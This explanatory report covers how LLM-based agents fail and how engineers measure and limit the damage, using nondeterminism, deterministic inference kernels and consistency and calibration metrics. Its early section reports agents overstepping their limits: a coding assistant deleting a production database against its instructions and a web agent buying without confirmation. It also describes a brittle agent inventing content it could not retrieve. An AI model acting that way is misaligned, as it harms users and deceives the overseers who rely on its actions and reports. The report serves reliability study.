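# Reliability of LLM-based agents: how they fail and how engineers limit the damage

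## What an agent is and what conventional fault handling assumes

An LLM-based agent is a large language model (LLM) that ordinary software runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, a software tool carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which then chooses again. The model itself only produces text, but the tools turn some of that text into database queries, edited files, emails and payments. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) reports that organisations already use agents to process documents, answer customers and write production code.

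Agents also make mistakes when nobody is attacking them. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists some public cases. Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database although its instructions forbade it, and OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Such failures differ from ordinary software faults in three ways. They can be stochastic, meaning that a task fails in one run and succeeds in the next although nothing visible has changed. They can be emergent, arising from a sequence of steps or an interaction of parts that each pass their own checks. They can also be opaque, meaning that nobody notices them, or that nobody can find or explain the step responsible.

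### The agent loop

Take an invented example, a support agent at an online shop. A customer writes that a lamp arrived broken and asks for the money back. The agent should look up the order, issue an $80 refund and email the customer to confirm it. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how the loop works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the same steps would handle the lamp:

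1. A program called the harness assembles a prompt. It contains standing instructions, a list of the available tools with their parameters, and the customer's message. The harness sends the prompt to the model, which returns a series of tokens, the fragments of text in which language models read and write.
2. The harness parses this output. If it is a plain message, the loop ends. If it contains a tool call, which is a structured request naming a function and its arguments, the loop goes on. Here the call names the order-lookup function and gives order number 4417.
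3. The harness executes the call by running a query on the shop's database. The model has no direct access to the database.
4. The query returns a result: one lamp, $80, delivered on Tuesday.
5. The harness appends the call and the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt to the model.

On the second pass the model outputs a call to the refund tool for $80, and on the third it outputs a call to the email tool. On the fourth it outputs a sentence telling the customer the money is on its way, and the harness stops. This is one run, with four queries to the model and three tool calls. The ordered record of outputs, calls and results is the run's trajectory.

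The harness is conventional code. Besides passing messages along, it can hold back a call until a human approves it and restrict what a tool can access. Codex confines its own command-line tool to a sandbox, but Bolin notes that tools from outside providers have to enforce their own limits. Reid and colleagues use "harness" only for the software that runs the loop and call the added tools and memory modules a "scaffold", while the AI company Anthropic treats the two words as synonyms. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that a test of an agent always tests the model and the harness together, so a bad score may come from either.

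Two details of the loop cause trouble later. The first is memory. Codex resends the conversation with every request, so the model works from whatever the prompt contains at that moment. Every model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens for input and output combined, and a single turn may involve hundreds of tool calls. When the prompt passes a set length, Codex therefore replaces the conversation so far with a shorter list of items that represents it. A detail lost in the replacement, such as the customer's remark that she has already had a partial refund, may no longer influence the next action.

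The other detail is that a run ends when the model produces a message without a tool call, whether or not the shop's accounts have changed. Anthropic therefore separates the transcript of a run from its outcome, the final state of the environment. An agent may close with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome depends on whether the reservation exists in the database. Likewise, the lamp agent's last sentence is no evidence that the $80 was transferred.

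### Fault, error and failure

Engineers who study dependable computing distinguish between failures, errors and faults. A joint committee began work on common definitions in 1980, and *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, refined them in 2004. A failure is an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the judged or supposed cause of an error.

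Suppose the shop's database stores prices in cents, and the description of the lookup tool omits this. The omission is a fault, which lies dormant as long as customers only ask about delivery dates. When the lamp's price comes back as 8000 and the model's next output treats it as dollars, the run contains an error. If the payment service then pays out $8,000, the system has failed. If the payment service rejects any refund larger than the original charge, the error stops there and the customer never sees it. Avižienis and colleagues stress that many errors never reach the outside of the system. Those that do spread form a chain, because one component's failure is a fault for the next.

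The definition of failure depends on what counts as correct service. Avižienis and colleagues allow that a system can meet its written specification and still fail its users because the specification was wrong, and that some failures are matters of judgment. These problems come up constantly with agents, since the specification is often a page of instructions in English. Anthropic describes a test in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 had to book a flight and found a loophole in the airline's policy. The test counted the run as a failure, although the user ended up with a better solution than the test's designers had foreseen. A refund agent can also pay the right person the right amount but skip the identity check. Whether that run failed depends on whether the shop cares only about the result.

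### Three assumptions behind ordinary fault handling

To remove a fault from a program, developers check the program against some condition, diagnose why the condition does not hold, correct the code, and check again to make sure the correction has broken nothing else. This routine works well when the fault can be reproduced, can be traced to a component that breaks its contract, and produces a visible error.

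*Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) gives some evidence of how well these assumptions hold for ordinary software. It examined 198 user-reported failures in five widely used distributed systems, meaning databases and similar software spread over many machines. Of these, 147 (74%) were deterministic, meaning that the right sequence of inputs was guaranteed to cause them. A unit test, a short program that exercises one piece of code, could reproduce 77% of the failures, and in 76% the system had printed an explicit failure message. These figures probably make conventional software look slightly better than it is, because the sample came from bug-tracker tickets for failures that developers had confirmed and resolved, which leaves out failures that nobody noticed.

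Regression tests assume that bugs are reproducible. After fixing a bug, a developer writes a test that triggers it and runs the test on every later version; a pass means that the bug has not come back. The assumption was never entirely safe. Gray (1985) observed in *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?* that faults in production software are often transient. Avižienis and colleagues call faults "solid" when developers can trigger them at will and "elusive" when they cannot, and classify most of the faults left in large, complex programs as elusive. An elusive fault depends on a rare combination of internal state and outside requests, so an engineer who recreated that combination would usually see the fault again.

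An agent breaks the assumption more thoroughly, because it can behave differently when the task and the visible starting conditions are identical. Rabanser and colleagues illustrate this with an airline agent that receives the same refund request five times and approves it three times. A regression test that ran that request once would pass or fail more or less by luck. (Where the variation comes from is a separate matter, and sampling is only part of it.)

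In modular debugging, each component has a contract that states what it accepts and what it returns. The developer locates a fault by checking one boundary after another until they find a component that received good input and returned bad output. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* describes conventional software as a contract between deterministic systems. Its example is a function that fetches the weather in New York the same way every time. An agent that uses a tool is less predictable. When a user asks whether to bring an umbrella, the agent might call the weather tool, answer from general knowledge, or ask where the user is. All of these are reasonable, and it is hard to write a contract that permits them and still excludes the bad choices.

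So an agent can fail even when no component has broken its contract. Suppose the customer has placed two orders and does not give an order number. The lookup tool returns the most recent order, as documented. The model requests a refund for that order, the payment service pays it, and the customer gets money back for a kettle that works. A developer who inspects the three parts separately will find no fault in any of them.

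Conventional systems also fail in this way. In the Toronto group's sample, 77% of the failures needed more than one input event, and the order of events mattered in 88% of those. In one case in the Hadoop file system, three routine events (an upload, an addition to the same file and the start of a second storage machine) together left a block of data with too few copies, because a version number in a queue had gone stale. Logging made such cases tractable. In 84% of all the failures, the log contained every triggering event.

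An agent's developers may not be able to tell why it failed. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from Claude Research, an Anthropic system in which a lead agent assigns searches to other agents. Users complained that the system missed information that was easy to find. The team could not tell whether the cause was poor queries, poor choice of sources or failing tools until it added tracing, a step-by-step record of each run.

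Exception handling assumes that a program will detect and signal its faults. An exception is the signal a program raises when an operation goes wrong, and a handler is the code that responds to it. Gray wanted every software module to be "fail-fast". In the passage quoted in *Background on “fail fast”* (2024), he says a module should either work correctly or detect the fault, signal it and stop. But signalling a fault helps only if the handler responds properly. Yuan and colleagues traced 92% of the catastrophic failures in their sample, those that affected all or most users, to bad handling of non-fatal errors that the software had explicitly signalled. Some of the handlers were empty or only wrote a line to the log.

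An agent's mistakes can get past this defence because a wrong action is often a valid one. A refund for the kettle raises no exception because the request has the right format, the amount is within limits and the payment service reports success. When a tool does signal an error, the harness typically turns it into text and adds it to the prompt, which leaves much of the handling to the model. Rabanser and colleagues describe a research agent whose search tool returns "503 Service Unavailable". A good agent tries again or uses another search engine, while a brittle one may take the error to mean that no results exist, give up, or make up the content it failed to retrieve. In the worst case, the user receives a fluent answer and the error is visible only in the trajectory.

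Conventional fault handling is still useful for an agent's harness, tools and databases, because engineers can test and debug them like any other software. The problems arise in decisions that pass through the model.

### Reliability, capability and security

Capability is whether an agent can do a task at all, while reliability, as Reid and colleagues use the term, is whether it succeeds consistently over repeated trials. A capable agent can easily be unreliable. Handling the lamp refund correctly once shows that an agent can do it, but a shop that receives a thousand such requests a week needs to know how many of them will go wrong, and how.

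An agent's success rate doesn't show whether its failures are predictable. Suppose two agents each succeed 60% of the time. The first always succeeds on the same 60% of requests and always fails on the rest, perhaps because it can't handle gift cards, so the shop can send gift-card requests to a human and leave the others to the agent. The second has a 60% chance of success on every request, so the shop can't tell in advance which ones will fail, and somebody would have to check them all.

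One objection to measuring reliability separately is that sufficiently capable models will be reliable anyway. Rabanser and colleagues agree that an agent that never fails is perfectly consistent, but reply that current models are far from that limit on realistic tasks and that researchers keep writing harder tests as the models improve. This reply is convincing for general-purpose agents. It is weaker for an agent with one narrow job, which may succeed so close to 100% of the time that little variation remains to measure, though its rare failures may still be serious.

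Classical reliability engineering defines reliability more strictly, as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. To use this definition, an engineer needs an agreed meaning of failure, a description of the demands the system will face, and limits on its operating conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that agents currently lack all three, because users can type anything and the surrounding tools and data keep changing. This is probably too pessimistic for the lamp shop, which could roughly describe the demands from a year of old support tickets, but it seems right for an assistant that browses the open web.

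Security is a system's ability to withstand an attacker. If the lamp agent refunds $800 because it misread a price, that is a reliability failure, but the same refund is a security failure if a customer caused it by planting text in an email, even though the accounts look the same afterwards. The difference affects the remedy because accidents occur at whatever rate normal traffic produces them, while an attacker searches for an input that works and then repeats it. The two kinds of failure can overlap. When an agent skips the identity check for a genuine account holder, it does no harm that day, but an impostor could exploit the same weakness.

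For reliability in this accidental sense, Rabanser and colleagues propose four dimensions, which they drew from engineering practice in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and car manufacturing:

- Consistency is whether the agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task under the same conditions. The lamp should earn a refund every time or never.
- Robustness is whether performance holds up when conditions change in ways that should not matter, such as a tool timing out, a date arriving in another format, or a customer writing "send my money back" instead of "refund".
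- Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence indicates when it is likely to fail, so that a person can take over the doubtful cases.
- Safety, which they use narrowly to mean bounded severity, is how much harm follows when the agent does fail. A confirmation email with a spelling mistake and a refund to a stranger both count as failures, and no shop would treat them as equal.

They score the first three together but keep severity separate, because an average would hide the disasters caused by an agent that behaves well 99% of the time. They also accept that a high score on a dimension is not always desirable. For example, a brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas on every run would be consistent but of little use.

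The score an agent needs depends on whether a person checks its output before it takes effect. A 90% success rate may save a clerk a good deal of time if the lamp agent only drafts refunds for the clerk to approve, but if the agent pays refunds unattended, the errors in the other 10% reach the accounts unchecked.

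## Stochastic failures: why identical runs differ

An airline agent fails stochastically if it approves only three of five identical refund requests with no visible change between runs. The runs usually differ in something the customer can't see, perhaps a random number, the load on a server or the contents of a database.

In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) sort this variation by the layer of the system where it starts. The five sources they list are token sampling, the model's computation on a server, prompt construction, the harness's parsing and retries, and the responses of tools and the outside world. Their table also includes a sixth layer, the business consequence, where the damage appears. Developers often make a program with random parts repeatable by fixing its seed, the number from which its random number generator starts. In an agent, a seed controls only token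 sampling, and a change in any other layer can still lead to different tokens.

### Token sampling

A language model generates text one token at a time. At each step it computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, which typically holds tens or hundreds of thousands of them. A piece of software called the decoder turns the scores into probabilities, picks one token and appends it to the text, and the model then scores the whole vocabulary again. The conversion uses the softmax function:

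p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, p_i is its probability, and T is the temperature, a setting that the developer chooses.

Suppose the lamp agent has looked up the order and started to write its next tool call. To keep the arithmetic short, assume only three tokens are possible: "issue", which begins the name of the refund tool; "escalate", which begins the name of a tool that passes the case to a human; and "ask", which begins a question to the customer. Their scores are 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1, the exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%.

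The decoder samples a token by laying these probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and drawing a pseudo-random number. A number below 0.665 selects "issue", one from 0.665 to 0.910 selects "escalate", and anything higher selects "ask". In Monday's run the draw is 0.41, which selects "issue", and the customer gets her $80. In Tuesday's run the draw is 0.72, so the model calls the escalation tool instead and the case joins a queue for a human. The two runs are identical up to that token. If the shop promises immediate refunds for broken goods, Tuesday's run has failed.

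The temperature changes how often this happens:

| Temperature | "issue" | "escalate" | "ask" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |

At temperature 0.5, Tuesday's draw of 0.72 would have produced a refund. Many decoders also discard unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the most probable tokens, while top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose combined probability reaches a chosen total. Neither would normally remove "escalate" here, because it is the second most likely token.

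A different token often changes only the phrasing of a chatbot's reply, but Hydari and Iqbal point out that in an agent the effect passes through two loops. First, the new token changes the tokens that follow it. Second, if the finished text is a different tool call, the tool returns a different result, which changes the prompt for every later step.

A seed works well against this kind of variation because a pseudo-random number generator produces the same draws whenever it starts from the same number. Hydari and Iqbal supply a script that loads two copies of GPT-2, a small, old language model, and gives both the same seed. Both copies sample, but they should produce the same text on an ordinary processor with matching software. The seed fixes the draws but not the probabilities. If something else lowers the probability of "issue" from 66.5% to 66.3%, a draw of 0.664 selects "escalate" instead.

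### Why temperature zero does not guarantee identical output

At temperature zero, the softmax formula would divide by zero, so decoders instead pick the highest-scoring token at every step, which is known as greedy decoding. This involves no random numbers, so the same prompt ought to give the same text.

Even at temperature zero, a model often gives different answers to the same prompt. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 distinct answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight as "New York City".

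The differences start with rounding. Computers store most of a model's numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the sum. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits rounds 1004 to 1000, so if it starts with 1000 and adds 4 twice, it still has 1000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1000 plus 8 rounds to 1010.

The order changes because servers process requests in batches. To use its hardware fully, a server combines the lamp customer's request with whatever others have arrived. The routines that do the arithmetic on the graphics processor (GPU), called kernels, divide up the work according to the size of the batch. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) gives an example with four numbers to add. When a request is alone, the kernel splits the sum between two processing units and computes (a + b) + (c + d). When there are four requests,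 each unit has enough to do without splitting, so the kernel adds a, b, c and d in sequence. The two results can differ in their last digits.

Thinking Machines Lab argues that identical requests to a language model can get different answers because the server's other requests vary with traffic. A server that received exactly the same set of requests would return exactly the same answers, but a customer controls only one request in the set. A popular explanation is that thousands of parallel processing units finish in an unpredictable order, which affects the sum. The lab considers this mostly wrong for language models, because the computation that turns a prompt into scores doesn't normally use operations that depend on which unit finishes first. Repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly equal results.

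These tiny differences usually have no effect because the most likely token leads by a wide margin. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran prompts 50 times alongside varying other requests, on four models and four types of AI chip. Token probabilities near 0 or 1 barely changed, while those between roughly 0.1 and 0.9 changed noticeably, and the pattern was much the same for every model and chip. The softmax function explains this pattern, because a small change in a token's score has little effect on its probability when one token dominates but a much larger effect when two are close. Rounding can also reverse the ranking of two tokens, which changing the temperature never does.

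An agent's close calls are likely to include unclear cases, such as a customer who may or may not qualify for a refund, so server load may change the decisions that need the most care. Some evidence suggests that unclear tasks produce more variation. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) compared six models and found that on one measure of consistency, ambiguous wording made more difference than the choice of model. The comparison is rough, because the study reports the two effects in different units, and on its other measure one Llama model differed clearly from the rest.

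Once two runs differ by one token, everything after it usually changes too. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) processed 350 requests one at a time and then repeated them on a busy server. The two versions of a response typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference, almost no positions had the same token.

Server load can change individual answers while barely affecting overall accuracy. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 1,319 school mathematics problems to the model Qwen3-30B at three levels of server load, using greedy decoding throughout. The load alone changed the wording of 790 solutions and the final answer to 33 problems, but overall accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%. Someone who only wants a benchmark score could therefore ignore the effect, though it matters to a customer who needs the answer to one of those 33 problems.

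Near-greedy settings don't make an agent's actions repeatable either. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) ran clinical tasks five times each with agents that place medical orders. A Llama model at a near-greedy setting passed ten of the ordering tasks at least once, and its orders differed between runs in all ten. In eight of them, it passed some runs and failed others. It passed every run of the other two, where the order's label changed but its identifying code did not.

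A seed doesn't control rounding or prevent a provider from updating the model or its servers. Hydari and Iqbal note that when OpenAI offered a seed setting in 2023, it called the resulting determinism best-effort for that reason.

### What identical output costs

The direct remedy is to use batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch. When Thinking Machines Lab used them, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical, but the kernels were slower. In a separate speed test with a smaller model on one GPU, generating 1,000 short texts took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with a first deterministic version and 42 seconds after an improvement to one kernel.

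Deterministic kernels are slower because they can't choose whether to split a sum based on the batch size. Always splitting wastes effort on large batches, and never splitting leaves hardware idle on small ones. Gond and colleagues found that the deterministic mode of SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, processed 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second than the normal mode. Every request in a batch goes through the same kernels, so one request that needs repeatable output slows down the rest. When one of 11 requests in progress needed determinism, output fell from 931 to 415 tokens per second.

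Their alternative, LLM-42, makes output deterministic only for requests where the caller asks for it. The server first generates a few dozen tokens with its normal fast kernels. It then feeds those tokens through the model again in a block of fixed size, so that the additions always happen in the same order, and compares the results. If the tokens match, the server releases them. If they don't, it keeps the ones before the mismatch, takes the next token from the check, discards the rest and continues from there. Because the server releases only checked tokens, the harness never acts on a discarded tool call. In the test with 11 requests, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second.

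Newer systems have reduced the slowdown further. Zhao and colleagues pad each batch to a fixed size while the model generates its answers, so that the standard kernels always divide the work the same way. Detent, by Xin and colleagues, keeps many of the fast kernels but fixes in advance the settings that normally depend on the batch. Its time per token was 1.04 to 1.17 times normal, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes of two popular serving programs, although some of the worst figures come from overloaded servers whose queues kept growing. Xin and colleagues also rebuilt LLM-42 for comparison. Their version was slower than Detent on live chat traffic even when only 2% of its requests were deterministic, but slightly faster on batches of long documents when at most a fifth were.

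So speed is becoming a weak reason to accept rounding differences, at least for organisations that run their own models. Customers of a commercial service depend on what the provider offers. The guarantee is also narrow, because Zhao and colleagues exclude changes in hardware, kernel version, number format and how a model is divided among GPUs, any of which can alter the arithmetic.

### Prompts, retries and tools

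Even a deterministic model can give different answers when its prompt changes, and the customer's message is only part of the prompt that the harness assembles. If a search of the shop's policy documents returns a different paragraph from one run to the next, the model receives a different prompt even though the customer typed the same words.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a change the company made to its coding agent in March 2026. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, the harness was supposed to drop the model's older reasoning once, to save time when the user returned. Because of a bug, it dropped the reasoning again on every later turn. The model went on editing files with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users complained of forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool calls. Two people could give the same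 instruction and get work of different quality because one of them had left the session idle for over an hour. Fixing a seed would not have helped, since the prompts differed. To rule out this source of variation, developers have to save the assembled prompt and resend it unchanged.

After the model answers, the harness has to interpret the answer, and timing at this stage can make runs differ. If the harness allows a tool ten seconds to respond, a lookup that takes 9.8 seconds in one run succeeds, while one that takes 10.2 seconds in another triggers an error message and a second attempt. The error message goes into the prompt, so the model's input also differs between the runs. Fixing the random seed has no effect on the delay. If the random draws continue from one model call to the next, the extra call also uses some of them up, and every later step gets different numbers from the same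 seed. Developers can control this layer in a test by fixing the parser, the validation rules and the timing, but a live system will always have some slow responses.

Finally, the data that tools return can change between runs. The delivery company's database may list the lamp as "in transit" at 9:59 and "delivered" at 10:01, and an agent that refuses a refund at the earlier time and pays it at the later one may be right both times. Such differences are failures only when they should not have affected the result. Setting a seed doesn't keep a web page or database row from changing, but test engineers can give the agent a frozen copy of the data or recorded tool results. The recordings also let them replay a failed run.

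### How this differs from a Heisenbug

Programmers have long known about bugs that come and go. In a 1985 paper on why computers stop, Gray called them Heisenbugs, after Werner Heisenberg, because they tend to disappear when an engineer looks for them. They depend on a rare internal state, such as two processes reaching the same record at the same moment. Gray's remedy was to restart from a clean state and retry, which usually works because the rare state is unlikely to recur.

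The software beneath an agent has traditional Heisenbugs. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes one in the code that selects tokens on a type of Google chip. A shortcut for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The bug's behaviour also changed depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. The bug still had a definite location, and the engineers removed it by replacing the shortcut with an exact method.

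Tuesday's escalation has no such location. The model computed its scores correctly, the decoder sampled from them as designed, and the tool did what the call requested. A developer can shift the probabilities by rewriting the instructions, lowering the temperature or changing the model, but there is no faulty line of code to correct. Retrying, the old remedy, is also less effective here because it draws again from the same probabilities. In the example, a retry misses the refund 33.5% of the time, just as the original attempt did, and two attempts would both miss it about 11% of the time. If the model gave "escalate" a probability of 99%, retrying would rarely help. Somebody also has to notice that the original attempt went wrong before there is any reason to retry.

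Normal variation also makes ordinary bugs harder to find. In a conventional program, a sudden wrong answer to a familiar input is a clear sign of a bug, but an agent's developers expect some wrong answers and may well attribute a real bug to chance. When users began to complain in August 2025, Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. Its own tests missed the problem, partly because the model often recovered from isolated mistakes.

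### A deterministic agent can still be unreliable

An agent that always produces the same output is not necessarily reliable. In the example, greedy decoding always selects "issue". If a refund is the right action, the success rate on that request rises from 66.5% to 100%. But if the shop's policy requires escalation, perhaps because the customer has already had a partial refund, the success rate falls from 24.5% to zero, and the agent makes the same mistake every time. Across many requests, the gains and losses may roughly cancel out.

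In the mathematics test by Xin and colleagues, removing the effect of load made the answers repeatable and appears to have left accuracy about the same. SGLang's deterministic mode solved 93.6% of the problems with Qwen3-30B, and Detent solved between 93.5% and 94.2%. The standard server's accuracy was in the same range. Every server used greedy decoding, so the experiment isolates the effect of batching and does not measure the effect of sampling.

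Determinism is also less useful than it seems, because it applies only to identical prompts, which customers rarely send. Their names, order numbers, dates and wording differ, and each change alters the scores. If a new wording puts "escalate" slightly ahead, a greedy agent will escalate that version every time. A shop that tests one wording a hundred times on a deterministic agent therefore learns no more than it would from a single test. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) report in *Stochastic CHAOS* that models which look perfectly reliable on a standard prompt fail substantially more often when someone paraphrases it, reorders it or adds noise.

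Repeatable output is still useful for some purposes. It lets a developer change one line of the instructions and know that any difference in the result comes from that line. It also lets auditors rerun a request to check that the recorded answer is genuine.

### The case for keeping variation

Joshi and colleagues go further and argue that identical output should not be the default goal. A language model represents a range of possible answers with different probabilities, and in their view a single fixed answer hides how uncertain the model is. Some methods also depend on variation. Self-consistency, for example, samples several solutions to a problem and takes the most common answer, which has considerably raised scores on mathematics tests. Greedy decoding would produce the same solution each time, so there would be no different answers to compare. For the same reason, when an agent fails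 a task deterministically, retrying does not help unless something in the prompt changes.

They also argue that tests with a single fixed output underestimate rare, dangerous behaviour. This is persuasive for agents that sample in normal use, where a one-in-a-thousand action will eventually occur. It is less persuasive for an agent that uses greedy decoding in both testing and normal use, because the agent would never select the rare token on that exact prompt, although an untested wording could still trigger the behaviour.

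Sampling and repeatability are compatible. With batch-invariant computation and recorded seeds, a developer can run an agent under a hundred different seeds to see how its behaviour varies, then reproduce any run that went wrong. Xin and colleagues demonstrated this repeatability for text generation. They sampled 512 answers, reran them in different batches with the same seeds, and got bit-for-bit identical results.

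A shop needs its refund agent to have something closer to what Joshi and colleagues call semantic stability, where the outcome stays the same even if the words do not. The apology in the email can vary, but the decision to pay $80 should be the same for every customer with the same claim, however they phrase it.

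## Measuring how consistently an agent succeeds

A developer has to run an agent on the same claim several times to find out whether the outcome stays the same. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) points out that researchers usually attempt each task in a test only once and report the share of tasks that succeeded. That share estimates the agent's average success rate but doesn't show how its failures are spread across tasks.

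### Two agents that average 90%

Suppose the lamp shop tests two agents on a set of customer requests. Agent A has a 90% chance of success on every request. Agent B always succeeds on 90% of the requests and always fails on the rest. Both will score about 90% in a single run.

Two measures tell them apart. If an agent makes k independent attempts at a task, pass@k is the chance that at least one succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. For a task with success probability p:

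pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

The score for a whole test is the average over its tasks. With eight attempts, agent A has a pass^8 of 0.9^8, or 0.43, on every request. Agent B has a pass^8 of 1 on nine-tenths of the requests and 0 on the others, which averages 0.9. So if eight customers send the same request, agent A will get at least one of them wrong more often than not, while agent B will get all eight right or all eight wrong. Any agent that averages 90% has a pass^8 between these two extremes of 0.43 and 0.9.

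The order reverses on pass@8, where agent A scores almost exactly 1 and agent B scores 0.9. This measure is useful when something can check the results and the extra attempts do no harm. For example, a coding agent can make eight attempts at a bug fix and keep one that passes the tests. A shop's agent can't do the same with refunds, because each attempt pays out money.

Developers do not know p, so they estimate both measures from a limited number of runs. The estimate of pass^k is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. For example, five runs form ten possible pairs. If four of the runs succeeded, six of the pairs contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 0.6. Every pair contains at least one success, so the estimate of pass@2 is 1.

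Real agents fall between A and B. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 507 business tasks, such as refunds and booking changes, and ran each task 20 times. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of runs and completed 47.5% of the tasks all 20 times. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, succeeded in 57.4% of runs but completed only 17.6% of the tasks all 20 times. So about 71% of Opus 5's successes came on tasks it never failed, compared with 31% of Kimi K3's. The smaller Qwen3.8-27B completed 89.4% of the tasks at least once but only 10.9% all 20 times.

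### A score for outcome consistency

The value of pass^k depends on k. Rabanser and colleagues use a score that doesn't require choosing k. For each task they take the observed success rate p, compute (2p − 1)², and average the results over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The formula comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives (2p − 1)². Agent A scores 0.8², or 0.64, and agent B scores 1.

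An early draft of the study used a faulty version of this formula. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, the old version overestimated the variance and gave any task with mixed results a negative score, which the software then changed to zero. Four successes in five and three in five therefore both scored zero, while the corrected scores are 0.36 and 0.04. Older figures still appear in *New Paper*, an essay about the draft in which Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan gave a range of 30% to 75% for outcome consistency. The dashboard now shows 0.55 to 0.87 for a slightly larger set of models.

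An agent can get a high consistency score by failing every time. One agent on the dashboard completes 16.7% of its tasks but scores 0.80 for outcome consistency, while another completes 71.1% and scores 0.71. In *ChiProgramBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can reconstruct a circuit by experimenting with its pins, two models got similar scores in both trials only because they scored near zero each time. The consistency score is also too high when there are few runs, because an inconsistent agent will sometimes succeed five times in a row by luck. A five-run test would give agent A an average score of 0.71, not 0.64.

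### What the Princeton study tested and found

Rabanser's team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that may require an agent to browse the web, read files or run code. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline. A language model plays the customer, and a run succeeds if the airline's database ends in the correct state. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys, so the team used the remaining 26.

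Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. The team then varied the conditions. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, rewrote each instruction five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations. In other tests, the software renamed data fields and changed date formats, or injected faults such as timeouts and server errors into tool calls with a probability of 20%. For each type of change, the robustness score is the agent's accuracy under the change divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1.

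Over the 24 months the models span, accuracy rose steadily while the combined reliability score improved only slightly. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and almost absent on GAIA, where Princeton researchers found GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 no more reliable than their predecessors. The combined score rose slowly partly because it is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness, and 12 of the 15 agents already score above 0.9 for robustness, so a third of the score has little room to rise.

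Consistency was one of the weak areas, as agents that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they know more ways to solve a problem.

In the robustness tests, agents coped better with broken tools than with reworded instructions. Twelve of the 15 kept at least 95% of their accuracy when faults occurred, but the fault test may have been easy. In the team's published pseudocode, the test software retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery, before it passes the fault to the agent. If the experiments worked this way, agents saw a fault in only about 2% of calls.

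Rewording had a larger effect, with scores from 0.76 to 0.96. Most of the leading models handled it well on τ-bench, but several lost a good deal of accuracy on GAIA. The team's explanation is that an airline agent has only a few sensible tool calls to choose from, so a slight misreading does limited damage. On the open web, the same misreading can lead an agent to run a different search.

To measure predictability, the team asked each agent after a run how confident it was, from 0 to 100, that it had succeeded. Calibration is how closely the stated confidence matches the actual success rate. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure, so random ratings score 0.5. An agent that reports 70% confidence in every refund and gets 70% of them right has perfect calibration, but its ratings don't help the shop decide which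 refunds to check.

The team combines the two properties in the Brier score, which is 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and result (1 for a success, 0 for a failure). The agent that always reports 70% scores 0.79. If it instead reported 95% for the refunds it got right and 30% for those it got wrong, it would score 0.97.

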